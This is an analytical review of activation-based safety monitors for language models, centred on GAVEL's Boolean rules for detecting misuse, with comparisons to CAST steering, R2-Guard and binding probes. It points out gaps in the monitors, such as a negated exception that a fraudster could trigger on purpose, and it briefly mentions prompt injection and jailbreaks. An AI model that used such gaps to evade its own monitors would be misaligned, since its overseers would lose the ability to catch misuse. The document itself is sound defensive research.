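In their experiments, Rozenfeld and colleagues typically use a window that spans the whole conversation, though they suggest that shorter or adaptive windows may suit some behaviours better. With a whole-conversation window, an entry stays at 1 once it becomes 1. None of GAVEL's nine rules uses ¬, so each rule also stays true once it becomes true.

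A rule with NOT would be harder to use. Suppose an operator wanted to avoid alerts on crime stories and wrote "alert if threaten AND NOT fiction". If the first threat in a story came before the "fiction" detector fired, the system would raise a false alarm that later text couldn't undo. If the detector missed the fiction entirely, a threat would also cause a false alarm. In the nine published rules, a missed element can only cause a missed violation.

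### The phishing rule

Phishing messages lure people into revealing information or clicking malicious links. In GAVEL's readable syntax, which puts the action before the condition, a rule against writing them looks like this:

`refuse if task:create_content AND (directive:click OR directive:provide OR topic:personal_information)`

The corresponding formula is

c₈ ∧ (c₂ ∨ c₆ ∨ c₂₀)

where c₈ is "create content", c₂ is "click or enter", c₆ is "provide or give" and c₂₀ is "personal information".

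The GAVEL paper's readable version of the rule doesn't quite match the formula. It has "grant" where the formula has "provide or give", although "grant or approve" is a separate element, c₅. It also has personal information as a directive, while the paper's list of elements has it as a topic. These are probably slips in the write-up, but they could mislead a reviewer into expecting the rule to cover messages asking for remote access to a computer, which the formula has no condition for.

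The other eight rules have a similar structure:

| Misuse | Condition |
|---|---|
| SQL injection | craft SQL queries AND incorrect SQL syntax |
| Delusion | conspiratorial AND (engage emotionally OR masquerade as a human OR sycophantic) |
| Anti-LGBTQ content | create content AND LGBTQ+ AND (threaten OR spread hate speech) |
| Elections | create content AND electoral politics |
| Racism | create content AND ethnoracial identity AND (threaten OR spread hate speech) |
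| Tax scam | threaten AND taxation |
| Romance scam | engage emotionally AND (any of the seven directives OR payment tools) AND (build trust OR masquerade as a human) |
| E-commerce scam | personal information AND payment tools AND any of the seven directives |

This invented example applies the phishing rule to a conversation in which a user asks how banks contact their customers and then asks for a sample email. The table gives the highest probability for each element in four sentences of the model's replies. All four thresholds are 0.6, and the window covers the whole conversation.

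| Model's text | c₈ | c₂ | c₆ | c₂₀ | Presence vector (c₈, c₂, c₆, c₂₀) | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks usually write by post or email. | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 | (0, 0, 0, 0) | doesn't fire |
| Subject: A problem with your account | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.30 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | doesn't fire |
| We noticed an unusual payment on Tuesday. | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.41 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | doesn't fire |
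| Follow the link below to restore access. | 0.38 | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.22 | (1, 1, 0, 0) | fires |

By the last sentence, the probability of "create content" has fallen to 0.38, well below its threshold. The rule still fires because the window includes the subject line. If the window had covered only the last sentence, the presence vector would have been (0, 1, 0, 0) and the system would have missed the email.

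A long window can also combine unrelated detections. If a user asks for a birthday poem and an hour later asks how to reset a password, the model may write a poem and then tell the user to click "Forgot password", which is enough to satisfy the phishing rule.

### What happens when a rule fires

Rozenfeld and colleagues describe three ways to intervene. The system can stop the model, replace its output with a prepared response, or steer it by changing its activations. Their conference slides also include rules that only raise an alert.

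In one slide's example, someone uses the model to impersonate the US tax authority, and the presence vector for six elements is (1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1). Two of the slide's four rules fire on this vector: "steer if c₅ ∨ c₆" and "stop if c₁ ∧ c₅ ∧ c₆". The example ends with the model stopped, which is sensible, but an operator with many rules needs to decide in advance which action takes priority.

Rozenfeld and colleagues evaluated detection, which is all that an alert or a stop requires. They didn't test refusal or steering because they considered both well established and usable in GAVEL's rules as they are. That is reasonable for a prepared refusal, which the system only has to print, but less certain for steering, which may fail to change what the model does.

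Timing also matters for every action except an alert. In the phishing example, the rule fires only after the model has written most of the email. If the system checks the rule once per five-token segment, a few more tokens may appear before it acts. To keep harmful text from the user, an operator would have to hold back part of each reply until the system had checked it.

For an AI agent, the system could instead block a particular action. *AASE* uses probes in this way to defend agents against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the agent reads. It reports AUCs of at least 0.88 on a public test of such attacks across the models it covers.

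### How errors combine

Requiring several elements reduces a rule's false alarms less when their detectors tend to be wrong in the same conversations. The error rates in this part are illustrative and don't come from GAVEL's tests.

Suppose c₈ fires wrongly in 10% of permitted conversations and each of the three alternatives in the phishing rule does so in 5%. If the errors are independent, at least one alternative fires in 1 − 0.95³ of these conversations, or about 14%. The rule's false positive rate is then

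0.10 × (1 − 0.95³) ≈ 0.014

or about 1.4%, much lower than the 10% for "create content" alone.

If the detectors' errors aren't independent, the rule's false-alarm rate could be anywhere from 0 to 10%. In 1,000 permitted conversations, c₈ fires wrongly in 100 and each alternative in 50. The rule raises no false alarms if the alternatives never fire in any of those 100 conversations, and it flags all 100 if at least one alternative fires in each. The error rates of the separate detectors therefore don't determine the error rate of the rule, so someone has to test the rule itself.

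Errors are likely to coincide more often than they would by chance. The same network computes all 23 probabilities from the same activations, so an unusual piece of text may cause errors in several of them at once. Long conversations also give every detector more opportunities to be wrong. Suppose half of the conversations are long, and in these c₈ fires wrongly 18% of the time and at least one alternative fires wrongly 25% of the time. In the short ones, the figures are 2% and 3.5%. The overall averages are almost the same as before, but the rule's false positive rate rises from 1.4% to 2.3%, even though the errors are independent within each group.

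One token is enough to set an entry to 1, so a detector that fires wrongly on one token in 10,000, independently each time, does so at least once in about 18% of 2,000-token conversations (1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18). Lowering this to 1% would require an error rate of about one token in 200,000. A rule that required two such detectors to fire would fire wrongly in about 3.3% of these conversations. If both had to fire within a window of 200 tokens, the rate would drop below 0.8%. But a short window misses violations that develop slowly, such as a romance scam in which the model spends many messages building trust before it asks for money.

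A rule can also raise a false alarm when every detector is right. A shop's newsletter that invites customers to click on a link contains both "create content" and "click or enter", so the phishing rule flags it. Better detectors would not help, because the newsletter meets the rule's conditions. Even without a link, any permitted writing task satisfies the first half of the rule, so with the error rates above, the false positive rate on such tasks would be about 14% rather than 1.4%.

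Each added requirement also makes the rule miss more violations. The next table assumes that a real violation contains every required element, that each detector finds its element 95% of the time, and that each detector fires wrongly in 10% of permitted conversations. It also assumes that all errors are independent.

| Elements required | Violations caught | Permitted conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
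| 1 | 95% | 10% |
| 2 | 90% | 1% |
| 3 | 86% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 77% | 0.001% |

The three-element rule catches more violations when its detectors miss the same ones. It catches 95% if their misses always coincide and 85% if they never do. Joining alternatives with OR also helps the rule catch more violations, because it needs only one of them, but each alternative adds another source of false alarms.

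An operator could make up for the lost detections by lowering the thresholds, since a rule with several requirements can tolerate more false positives from each detector. But in GAVEL, rules that share an element also share its threshold. Lowering the threshold for "threaten" to catch more tax scams would also make the rules against racist and anti-LGBTQ content more sensitive. Separate thresholds for each rule would avoid this, but the operator would have more of them to calibrate.

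### A score instead of a yes or no

The presence vector treats a probability just above the threshold the same as one near 1. Rozenfeld and colleagues therefore also define a continuous score, so that an operator can make a whole rule more or less sensitive with one cutoff. For a rule that requires k elements, the score is the geometric mean of their probabilities:

S = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ)^(1/k)

Multiplying the probabilities makes the score depend on all of them. Taking the kth root keeps long rules from scoring low just because they have more elements. If every element has a probability of 0.9, the score is 0.9 no matter how many there are.

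Rozenfeld and colleagues claim that the score "drops precipitously" if any required element is missing, however high the other probabilities are. This is true of short rules but becomes less true as rules get longer. Suppose one element is missing, with a probability of 0.04, and all the others are at 0.99:

| Elements in the rule | Geometric mean | Lowest probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
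| 3 | 0.34 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.04 |

With a cutoff of 0.5, the five-element rule would fire even though one of its elements was almost certainly absent. The conversation would also score higher than one in which all five elements had a probability of 0.5. This happens because taking the root, which makes rules of different lengths comparable, also weakens the effect of a missing element.

GAVEL's rules have only two or three required elements, so the problem is mild. Anyone writing longer rules could use the lowest probability as the score, which stays at 0.04 in every row. This score ignores how strong the other elements are, but that matters less if the aim is to check that all of them are present.

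The published formula covers only rules whose elements are all required, and six of GAVEL's nine rules contain alternatives. Scoring the phishing rule requires reducing its alternatives, c₂, c₆ and c₂₀, to a single number. If all three are at 0.3, taking the highest gives 0.3, while treating them as independent gives a probability of 1 − 0.7³, or about 0.66, that at least one is present. With "create content" at 0.95, the geometric mean is 0.53 under the first method and 0.79 under the second. The formula also doesn't specify how to turn the probabilities of hundreds of tokens into one probability per element. Taking the highest over the window would match the presence vector, but would be just as sensitive to a single bad token.

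The score can also conflict with the ordinary rule. In a two-part rule, one element might have a probability of 0.25, which passes a threshold of 0.2, while the other has a probability of 0.9. The rule fires, but the geometric mean is only 0.47. An operator who switches from thresholds to scores therefore has to recalibrate the rule.

### Conditional activation steering

A year or so before GAVEL, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, had already connected a condition in a model's activations to an action. Their method, CAST, is a form of steering. Adding a "refusal" vector to a model's activations makes the model refuse harmless requests as well as harmful ones. CAST adds the vector only if the prompt meets a condition:

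h′ = h + f(sim(h, proj_c h)) × α × v

Here h is the activation, v is the behaviour vector, such as refusal, and α sets its strength. The condition vector c represents a kind of prompt, such as hate speech. The function f is 1 if the similarity passes a threshold and 0 otherwise.

The similarity is the cosine of the angle between h and its projection onto c, which is the part of h that lies along c. If h is (3, 4) and c is (1, 0), the projection is (3, 0) and the similarity is 9 ÷ (5 × 3) = 0.6. An activation of (−3, 4) also gives 0.6, so the similarity measures how closely h lines up with c in either direction. In practice, the researchers apply another nonlinear function to the projection to make the results more predictable.

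They find each vector by collecting contrasting examples, centring the activations around their average, and taking the direction along which the activations vary most. For refusal, they paired 100 ordinary instructions with 100 typical openings of refusals and of compliant answers, which gives 10,000 contrasting pairs. For harmful prompts, they generated 4,050 examples across 45 categories and paired each with a harmless instruction. A search then chooses the layer, the threshold, and whether the rule applies above or below that threshold. For Hermes 2 Pro, a model with eight billion parameters, the best rule was to refuse when the similarity at layer 7 was below 0.048. Thresholds for the Zephyr model were between 0.4 and 0.6, so a threshold that works on one model may not work on another.

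The table shows how often three of the seven tested models refused 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts:

| Model | Prompts | Unmodified | Refusal vector always added | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes 2 Pro | harmful | 19.3% | 98.0% | 83.3% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | harmless | 1.0% | 91.8% | 2.4% |
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | harmful | 45.8% | 100.0% | 90.7% |
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | harmless | 0.0% | 96.4% | 2.2% |
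| Danube 3 Chat | harmful | 46.2% | 77.1% | 69.8% |
| Danube 3 Chat | harmless | 0.6% | 46.0% | 1.8% |

The condition makes refusal selective, but the harmless prompts were easy to recognise. They included requests to correct a sentence or name a continent, so they don't show how CAST would treat a permitted question that closely resembles a harmful one.

The Danube results also show that detecting a violation doesn't guarantee preventing it. Even with the refusal vector added to every prompt, the model refused only 77% of the harmful ones, so a perfect detector linked to the same vector would have left almost a quarter of them unrefused. GAVEL's detection rates therefore don't measure how well its "steer" action would work.

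CAST can combine conditions with OR, as in "if hate speech or legal opinion, then refuse". Reversing the comparison gives NOT, so an operator can make a health assistant refuse everything that isn't about health. NOT rules also worked on kinds of prompt absent from the training data, such as gambling and malware. They worked better when the permitted topic was clearly distinct from the others, like hate speech, than when it was less distinct, like legal opinions.

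GAVEL's rules depend on AND, which Lee and colleagues didn't demonstrate. AND is mathematically possible in their method, since multiplying two switches gives 1 only when both are on. But their conditions were whole categories of prompt, such as crime planning and sexual content, and there is little reason to require two of those at once. AND becomes useful when the conditions are smaller parts of a violation.

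Rozenfeld and colleagues call CAST coarse-grained because it only lets users choose a steering vector for a detected category. This criticism is fair about the categories but overlooks CAST's support for OR and NOT. CAST's software also accepts several rules at once, each linking a condition to its own behaviour vector. The CAST researchers used this to add refusal for some topics while removing it for others, and found that the opposing rules could interfere with each other and weaken the added refusals.

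CAST checks the condition once, while the model reads the prompt, and if it is met, applies the behaviour vector to every token of the reply. This suits requests that are recognisably harmful from the start, but it can't respond to something that first appears in the model's answer, such as a threat in a conversation that began with an ordinary tax question.

Later work has mostly refined the intervention. DSAS replaces the on-off switch with the output of a probe, so that steering gets stronger as the unwanted behaviour becomes more evident. *GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) adds a step that selects which numbers in the activation to change, leaving out those that carry little information about the concept and those that already look more like the desired behaviour. On Gemma-3 4B, 6.5% of the unmodified model's continuations were toxic. DSAS reduced this to 3.5%, and adding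 the selection step reduced it to 0.5%, under the same limit on lost general ability.

*Don't Lose Focus* (2026) describes a variant that rotates an activation instead of adding a vector to it, and only if the activation already points towards the target feature. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) separates detection from intervention. A classifier detects whether a prompt concerns shutting the model down, and the system then tries up to five steering strengths and uses the smallest that changes the response enough.

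A GAVEL rule could trigger any of these interventions, but usually later than CAST would, because CAST determines whether to steer before the model writes its first word. Steering that begins partway through a phishing email would have to make the model abandon what it was writing, which the experiments on CAST didn't test.

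## What a rule about co-occurring concepts cannot express

GAVEL's tax scam rule fires when "threaten" and "taxation" have both appeared in the window. The presence vector records only that they appeared, so the rule can't depend on who threatened whom, which element came first, how long each lasted or how sure the detector was. Researchers have built methods for capturing each of these, but most work on text or images rather than activations.

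### Two conversations with the same presence vector

In an invented example, a fraudster sets up a model to phone people and pose as a tax official. It tells a victim, "You owe £3,000 in unpaid tax. Pay by five o'clock or officers will arrest you." In another conversation, a user asks how tax scams work. The model quotes the same two sentences, says that callers often use them, and advises the user to hang up.

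If the "threaten" detector responds to the quoted sentences, both conversations have a 1 for each element and the rule stops both. To separate them, the detector would have to distinguish making a threat from quoting one, and GAVEL's experiments don't test whether it can.

The model has the information it needs for this, because it processes the user's question and the words "callers often say" before it writes the quotation, and attention can carry both forward. But if a reply opened with the quotation and explained its source afterwards, the activations for the quoted words couldn't reflect the explanation, because each activation depends only on the text up to that point. With a window that spans the whole conversation, a false detection on the quotation would count no matter what followed.

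The detector for "threaten" might also fire on honest tax advice, such as "If you file late, you'll have to pay a penalty," because the concept's definition includes tax consequences. In their main results, Rozenfeld and colleagues report that the rule flagged 2% of harmless conversations related to tax scams, which suggests that it rarely flags ordinary tax questions. But if few of those conversations quoted a threat, the rate would be low even if the rule wrongly flagged every one that did.

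### A rule that covers more than its purpose

The elections rule combines "create content" with "electoral politics". It is meant to catch propaganda, but a neutral voter guide also meets both conditions because it is structured content about parties and candidates. The rule is right for a company that wants its chatbot to write nothing about elections, but for anyone else it forbids a useful service.

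This rule also flagged only 2% of related harmless conversations. Either few of them asked for written content, in which case the test is little evidence about voter guides, or the detectors respond to something narrower than their definitions. In the second case, the rule would work better in practice, but an auditor who relied on its wording would misjudge what it blocks.

An operator could repair the rule within the existing rule language by adding a third element, such as "take a side", and requiring all three. The rule would then let the neutral guide through, but it would also let through a guide that gives the wrong date for polling day. The correct and incorrect guides contain the same concepts and differ only in a fact that no element records.

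### Why "not present" is hard to establish

For the scam warning, the obvious repair is to add an exception:

threaten ∧ taxation ∧ ¬(warn about scams)

None of the nine published rules uses negation. Negation requires care because a 0 in the presence vector means only that no token passed the threshold. The element may be absent, or the detector may have missed it. Developers set thresholds high so that they can trust a 1, which makes a 0 less reliable.

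If the detector misses a real warning, the rule raises a false alarm, as with the crime stories earlier. A false detection does more damage, because one wrong token early in a scam call would trigger the exception and turn the rule off, so a later threat would go unflagged. In an ordinary element, the same error could cause a false alarm instead. A fraudster could also trigger the exception deliberately by having the model open each call with a warning about fraud.

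Systems that check images against written rules have the same difficulty. *Visual Compliance via Executable Safety Rule Entailment* (Kim, Kwack and colleagues, 2026) describes GUARDEN, which checks whether an image violates a safety rule. A language model first splits the rule into a tree of AND, OR and NOT. Each leaf is either an object in some state or a relation between two objects. Vision tools then look for these in the image, and a leaf counts as true only if they find it. If the rule requires a hairnet and the object detector misses one, "no hairnet" becomes true and the system reports a violation.

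GUARDEN reduces such errors by searching again with different words when the object detector's confidence is below 0.8. A vision-language model proposes the new words, such as a more common name for the object. On a benchmark covering food hygiene, construction, social media and advertising, GUARDEN reached an average F1 score of 78.7, 9.8 points above the best competing method. An activation monitor can't search a finished conversation with different words, but it could pass cases where an exception is uncertain to a language model that reads the text, as the laboratories' two-stage systems do with uncertain verdicts.

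### Who did what to whom

A model planning to deceive its user involves the same concepts as a user planning to deceive the model. The two cases differ in binding, the information about which concept belongs to which person or thing, and a presence vector does not record this information.

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, read binding from a model's activations. For a passage such as "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist.", their method outputs the statements WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist). It first uses probes on individual tokens to find the names and occupations. It then compares the tokens within a "binding subspace", a small part of the activation in which words that belong together are similar. "Greg" is similar to "nurse" there but not to "physicist", so the method pairs Greg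 with nurse.

Feng and colleagues trained the probes on simple template sentences, but the probes also worked on passages rewritten as short stories or translated into Spanish. The researchers also tested them with prompt injections, backdoors and gender bias, each of which can make a model answer unfaithfully about what it has read. The decoded statements stayed faithful to the passage even when the model's answers did not, as a monitor requires.

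The same method, applied to tax scams, might output Threatens(model, victim) for the first conversation and Threatens(fraudster, victim) for the second, and a rule could then forbid only the first. But the experiments used a fixed list of predicates and properties. Threats are harder to list than occupations, and often no single word in the text names the threat.

Whether a monitor can recover binding also depends on which part of the activation it reads. Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Bag of Concepts?* using sentences such as a doctor treating a nurse or a nurse treating a doctor. They varied the word order and grammar so that position alone wouldn't reveal the roles. They trained linear probes to tell from the activations whether a person was performing the action or receiving it. One probe read the full activation at the end of the sentence, another read only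 the part that the Jacobian lens (the technique from the Claude experiments described earlier) can translate into words, and a third read a random part of the same size. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Probe reads | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full activation | 98.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Part the lens can express | 58.7% | 57.3% | 57.4% |
| Random part of the same size | 64.3% | 58.9% | 59.0% |

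The roles are present in the activations but nearly absent from the part that is easiest to read as words. A monitor that used only that part would show "deceive", "model" and "user", but not who plans to deceive whom.

The accuracy of nearly 98% did not hold when Dawlah and colleagues tested the probe on a pair of people left out of its training. Accuracy on the full activation was 59–64% at the person's name and only 28% at the end of the sentence. They attribute the below-chance result to how they set up the test. Still, a probe trained to detect roles in doctors and nurses may not detect them in fraudsters and victims.

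Other work suggests that binding can be read from a model but is awkward to monitor. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) reports that models bind entities to attributes through a small subspace that mainly encodes the order in which the entities appear. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) proposes monitoring such a subspace, but finds that its position shifts with the context in a consistent way. A binding probe may therefore need realigning for each kind of conversation.

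GAVEL's inputs may well contain the roles, because it reads attention outputs from fourteen layers rather than the part visible through the lens. But its training labels don't include the roles, and a single bit for "threaten" couldn't record who is threatening whom.

### Order and duration

In a romance scam, the scammer builds trust before asking for money. GAVEL's rule doesn't depend on the order, so it also fires if a model helps someone with a bank transfer and then uses affectionate language to console them about a divorce.

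Temporal logic adds operators for time to AND, OR and NOT. Engineers use it in runtime monitoring, where a program checks a running system against a formula after each step. One useful operator is ONCE, which is true if something is true now or was true at any earlier step. With a whole-conversation window, GAVEL's presence vector amounts to applying ONCE to each element separately:

ONCE(payment) ∧ ONCE(trust)

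A temporal rule can put one operator inside another:

ONCE(payment ∧ ONCE(trust))

This is true only if trust-building came before the payment request or at the same step, so it excludes the user who was consoled after the transfer. The monitor doesn't have to store the conversation to check it. It keeps one bit for each ONCE and updates it at every step:

once_t = p_t ∨ once_{t−1}

where p_t is 1 if the condition inside the operator holds at step t. SINCE is almost as cheap. "No identity check SINCE the payment request" becomes true at the request and stays true until a check takes place.

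Requiring a concept to be detected in several replies in a row can filter out isolated errors. With one false detection per thousand tokens, a 200-token reply has an 18% chance of containing at least one. If the errors are independent, the chance that three particular replies in a row all contain one is 0.6%. But this requirement also leads to more missed violations. A detector that finds 90% of the replies containing real threats would find all three in a row only 73% of the time.

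RoboGuard, a robotics system by Ravichandran and colleagues, applies temporal logic to the explicit steps of a plan rather than to a model's activations. It takes a language model's plan and safety specifications for the robot's surroundings, then produces a plan that complies with them. In tests that included worst-case jailbreaks, it reduced the execution of unsafe plans from 92% to below 2.5% without harming performance on safe ones.

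The order of events is harder to establish from activations. Attention carries earlier material forward, so a "taxation" detector may fire long after the topic has changed, or a "build trust" detector may fire again when money comes up. A temporal rule would then put events in the wrong order. The model may not keep a running record that a detector could read instead. According to *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026), language models tend to work out an object's state when a question requires it, rather than update a full picture of the world at each step. If a rule depends on whether a victim has already refused to pay, the monitor should keep its own record.

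Rozenfeld and colleagues leave better windowing to future work and expect GAVEL's rule language to grow in this direction.

### Weighing uncertain evidence

GAVEL's continuous score covers only rules that require every element. Markov logic networks are a more general way to combine uncertain detections because they can handle any logical formula. *R2-Guard* (Kang and Li, 2025) uses them to moderate text. Separate classifiers score a prompt or reply for categories such as "self-harm" and "sexual", and for "unsafe" overall. R2-Guard then combines these scores into a revised probability that the text is unsafe.

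The revision uses rules such as "self-harm implies unsafe", each with a weight. The system considers every possible world, meaning every way of making the categories and "unsafe" true or false. It gives each world μ a value:

F(μ) = (product of the classifiers' probabilities for μ) × exp(sum of the weights of the rules that μ satisfies)

The final probability is the total value of the worlds in which "unsafe" is true, divided by the total value of all worlds. In Kang and Li's example, four scores between 0.32 and 0.48, including 0.48 for "unsafe", lead to a final probability of 0.63.

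A version for tax scams might start with a probability of 0.5 for "violation" and 0.9 for "taxation". The rule "threaten and taxation imply violation" has a weight of 2. We can also add the reverse rule, "violation implies threaten and taxation", with the same weight:

| Probability of "threaten" | First rule only | Both rules |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.19 |

With only the first rule, a conversation that almost certainly contains no threat still scores 0.52. An implication is satisfied whenever its "if" part is false, so the lack of a threat provides no evidence against a violation. Adding the reverse rule corrects this. Both rules look reasonable, and a reviewer might not notice how much leaving one out changes the score.

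Kang and Li report that R2-Guard outperformed LlamaGuard, Meta's text classifier, by 30.4% on the ToxicChat benchmark and by 59.5% against jailbreaks. Operators can add a new category by editing the rules. However, the number of possible worlds doubles with each variable. GAVEL's 23 elements and one verdict would give about 16.8 million worlds, although a single rule needs only its own elements. Kang and Li also offer probabilistic circuits, which are faster because they group related categories.

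The method should also work with probabilities from activation detectors. Someone would have to set the weights, by hand or from labelled conversations, and choosing a weight of 2 rather than 3 is harder to explain to an auditor than an AND rule.

### Learning the concepts from the rule

All of these methods need detectors for their concepts. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Predicate Learning for Semantic Safe Robot Control*, train them from labels for whole rules. Their system, NEUPRO, takes a photograph of a robot at work, a set of human-written rules, and labels for whether the scene satisfies each relevant rule. It outputs a probability for each rule and for each predicate in it, such as "holding scissors" or "close to a person".

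NEUPRO computes AND by multiplying probabilities, NOT as 1 − x, and OR with a smooth version of the maximum. These operations are differentiable, so training can trace an error in the verdict back through the rule and adjust the predicates. In tests on all seven tasks together, NEUPRO classified 92% of scenes correctly, compared with 55% for the vision-language model Qwen3.5. It also distinguished a cup held above a laptop from a towel in the same position, using background knowledge about hard and soft objects. The test of the predicates themselves used only five images for each of eight predicates.

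Training through the rule could replace GAVEL's 300 texts per element with conversations labelled only "tax scam" or "not". But these labels don't identify which element is which, and p(threaten) × p(taxation) is the same in either order, so the detector could swap the two elements and still give perfect verdicts. It could also learn to detect the whole scam with one output and keep the other near 1. Sharing predicates among many rules limits this, and Ye and colleagues used 102 rules in one experiment. In GAVEL, "taxation" appears in only one rule, so nothing would correct the confusion. Training through the rule also reintroduces leakage, a problem in concept bottleneck models where a concept's score carries hidden information about the verdict.

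Ye and colleagues also note that NEUPRO cannot account for an object that its vision system fails to detect, and that it has no predicates for change over time because it evaluates single images.

### What a richer rule language costs

Adding roles to the rules requires a detector for binding, and adding order requires detectors that fire at the right moment. GUARDEN already uses separate tools for objects, written text and depth, and an error in any of them can change the verdict.

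Rules that depend on order are also harder to check. The tax scam rule has two elements, so a reviewer can examine all four combinations. The romance scam rule has eleven elements and 2,048 combinations, though its structure is still easy to read. If order matters, two elements over ten replies can produce 4¹⁰, or about a million, different histories. A reviewer can't list that many cases, though software can search them for contradictions.

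Rozenfeld and colleagues defend simple Boolean rules by arguing that safety-critical settings need exact definitions that people can audit. This is a good reason not to add operators without a clear need. But a reader can fully understand the tax scam rule and still not know whether it will block a scam warning, because that depends on what the "threaten" detector has learned.

An operator could keep the rule simple by making the element more specific, such as "the model threatens the person it is talking to". The detector would then have to identify who threatens whom. With three parties (the model, the user and someone else), there are six combinations, so covering them all would take six elements where GAVEL has one. The tax scam rule needs only the combinations in which the model makes the threat. The detector's training data would also have to include quoted and reported threats as negative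 examples, which GAVEL's current datasets have no way to label.

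## How accurately the rules have detected violations

Rozenfeld and colleagues' main experiment tested nine rules on conversations that broke them and on permitted conversations about the same subjects. GAVEL caught 94% of the violations and flagged fewer than 1% of the permitted conversations. It did much worse on a public collection of ordinary chats, flagging 8.8% of them, while a category detector flagged 3%.

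### The nine-category experiment

GPT-4.1 wrote the conversations and GPT-5 validated them. Each has 7 to 18 exchanges between a user and an assistant, because many violations, such as romance scams, take a while to emerge. Each category has 150 violations, 50 for setting the thresholds and 100 for the test, and 500 permitted conversations on closely related subjects. In the racism category, for example, the permitted conversations include cultural and historical questions about particular ethnic groups. In total, the test has 900 violations and 4,500 permitted conversations.

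The monitored model was Mistral-7B, though GAVEL's rules also ran on three other open models. The table gives averages over the nine categories for GAVEL, Meta's text classifier Llama Guard 4, the condition-checking step of the steering method CAST, and the category detector. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of violations that a monitor flags and the share of permitted conversations that it lets through. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0.5.

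| Method | AUC | Balanced accuracy | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAVEL | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| Category detector | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.07 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| CAST (detection only) | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.60 |

GAVEL's average false positive rate rounds to 0.00, but rates of 2% for elections and tax scams bring it to about 0.4%, or roughly 20 false alarms in 4,500 conversations.

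The figure of 0.93 for Llama Guard looks like a mistake. Its average true positive rate was 79% and its average false positive rate 3%, which gives a balanced accuracy of (0.79 + 0.97) ÷ 2 = 0.88. With that correction, the category detector is GAVEL's closest competitor on both AUC and balanced accuracy. The two compare as follows:

| Category | GAVEL TPR | GAVEL FPR | GAVEL AUC | Category detector TPR | Category detector FPR | Category detector AUC |
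|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 95% | 0% | 0.99 | 100% | 35% | 0.89 |
| SQL injection | 89% | 0% | 0.98 | 99% | 3% | 0.99 |
| Delusion | 90% | 0% | 0.99 | 95% | 7% | 0.98 |
| Anti-LGBTQ | 100% | 0% | 1.00 | 100% | 3% | 0.99 |
| Elections | 99% | 2% | 0.99 | 62% | 12% | 0.90 |
| Racism | 99% | 0% | 1.00 | 93% | 2% | 0.98 |
| Tax scam | 86% | 2% | 0.99 | 100% | 1% | 0.99 |
| Romance scam | 100% | 0% | 0.99 | 97% | 0% | 1.00 |
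| E-commerce scam | 90% | 0% | 0.99 | 79% | 0% | 1.00 |

Most of GAVEL's lead comes from phishing and elections. In the other seven categories, the category detector had an AUC of at least 0.98, and on tax scams it caught more violations than GAVEL with fewer false alarms. Part of the remaining gap is due to thresholds. The category detector missed 21% of the e-commerce scams although its AUC there was 1.00, meaning nearly every scam scored higher than nearly every permitted conversation. A lower threshold would have caught almost all of them with few additional false alarms. On phishing, the category detector's AUC was 0.89, and no threshold could have made it as accurate as GAVEL.

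Each category has 100 violations, so the measured true positive rates are uncertain by several percentage points. For instance, GAVEL's 86% on tax scams is compatible with an underlying rate of about 78% to 91%.

GAVEL's false positive rates also differ between experiments in the same paper. They average 0.4% in the main results, 1% in a comparison with GPT-4, and 2.7% in the comparison of attention outputs with feedforward values. For racism, the three rates are 0%, 2% and 9%. The true positive rates in the first two experiments are identical, so different thresholds probably aren't the reason. The researchers may have used different permitted conversations. Even the highest average is well below the category detector's 7%, so GAVEL does better on related conversations whichever average is right.

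### False alarms on ordinary conversations

A deployed monitor mostly sees conversations that have nothing to do with scams or hate speech. To estimate false alarms on such traffic, Rozenfeld and colleagues ran the monitors on 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, the collection of chatbot conversations, and DialogSum, the collection of everyday dialogues:

| Method | Related permitted conversations | UltraChat | DialogSum |
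|---|---|---|---|
| GAVEL | 0.4% | 8.8% | 0.8% |
| Category detector | 7% | 3% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 3% | 1% | 1% |
| CAST (detection only) | 60% | 2% | 61% |

The category detector raised fewer false alarms than GAVEL on UltraChat in both versions of the full results table. Its false alarm rate was 3% on UltraChat and 0% on the other collection in each version. For GAVEL, one version gives 8.8% and 0.8%, and the other gives 6% and 0%. If the 1,000 conversations were split equally between the collections, the 8.8% rate means GAVEL wrongly flagged 44 of the 500 from UltraChat and the category detector about 15, a larger gap than chance would normally produce.

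This limits the claim that GAVEL is more precise. Rozenfeld and colleagues conclude that it keeps false positives minimal on both natural and difficult conversations, which is fair for DialogSum but hard to accept for UltraChat. The results table in their ICLR slides includes the average of 0.00 but not the rates on ordinary conversations.

GAVEL did worse on ordinary chats than on conversations chosen to be difficult, which is odd. The number of rules may be one reason. If the researchers checked each difficult conversation only against the rule for its own category, it had one chance to cause a false alarm. They presumably checked each UltraChat conversation against all nine rules. Nine rules that each fire wrongly on 1% of conversations could together flag up to 9%, which is close to the observed rate. If so, the UltraChat figure is more realistic, because an operator would run all the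 rules at once. But the number of rules doesn't explain why GAVEL did worse than the category detector, which also had nine chances to be wrong.

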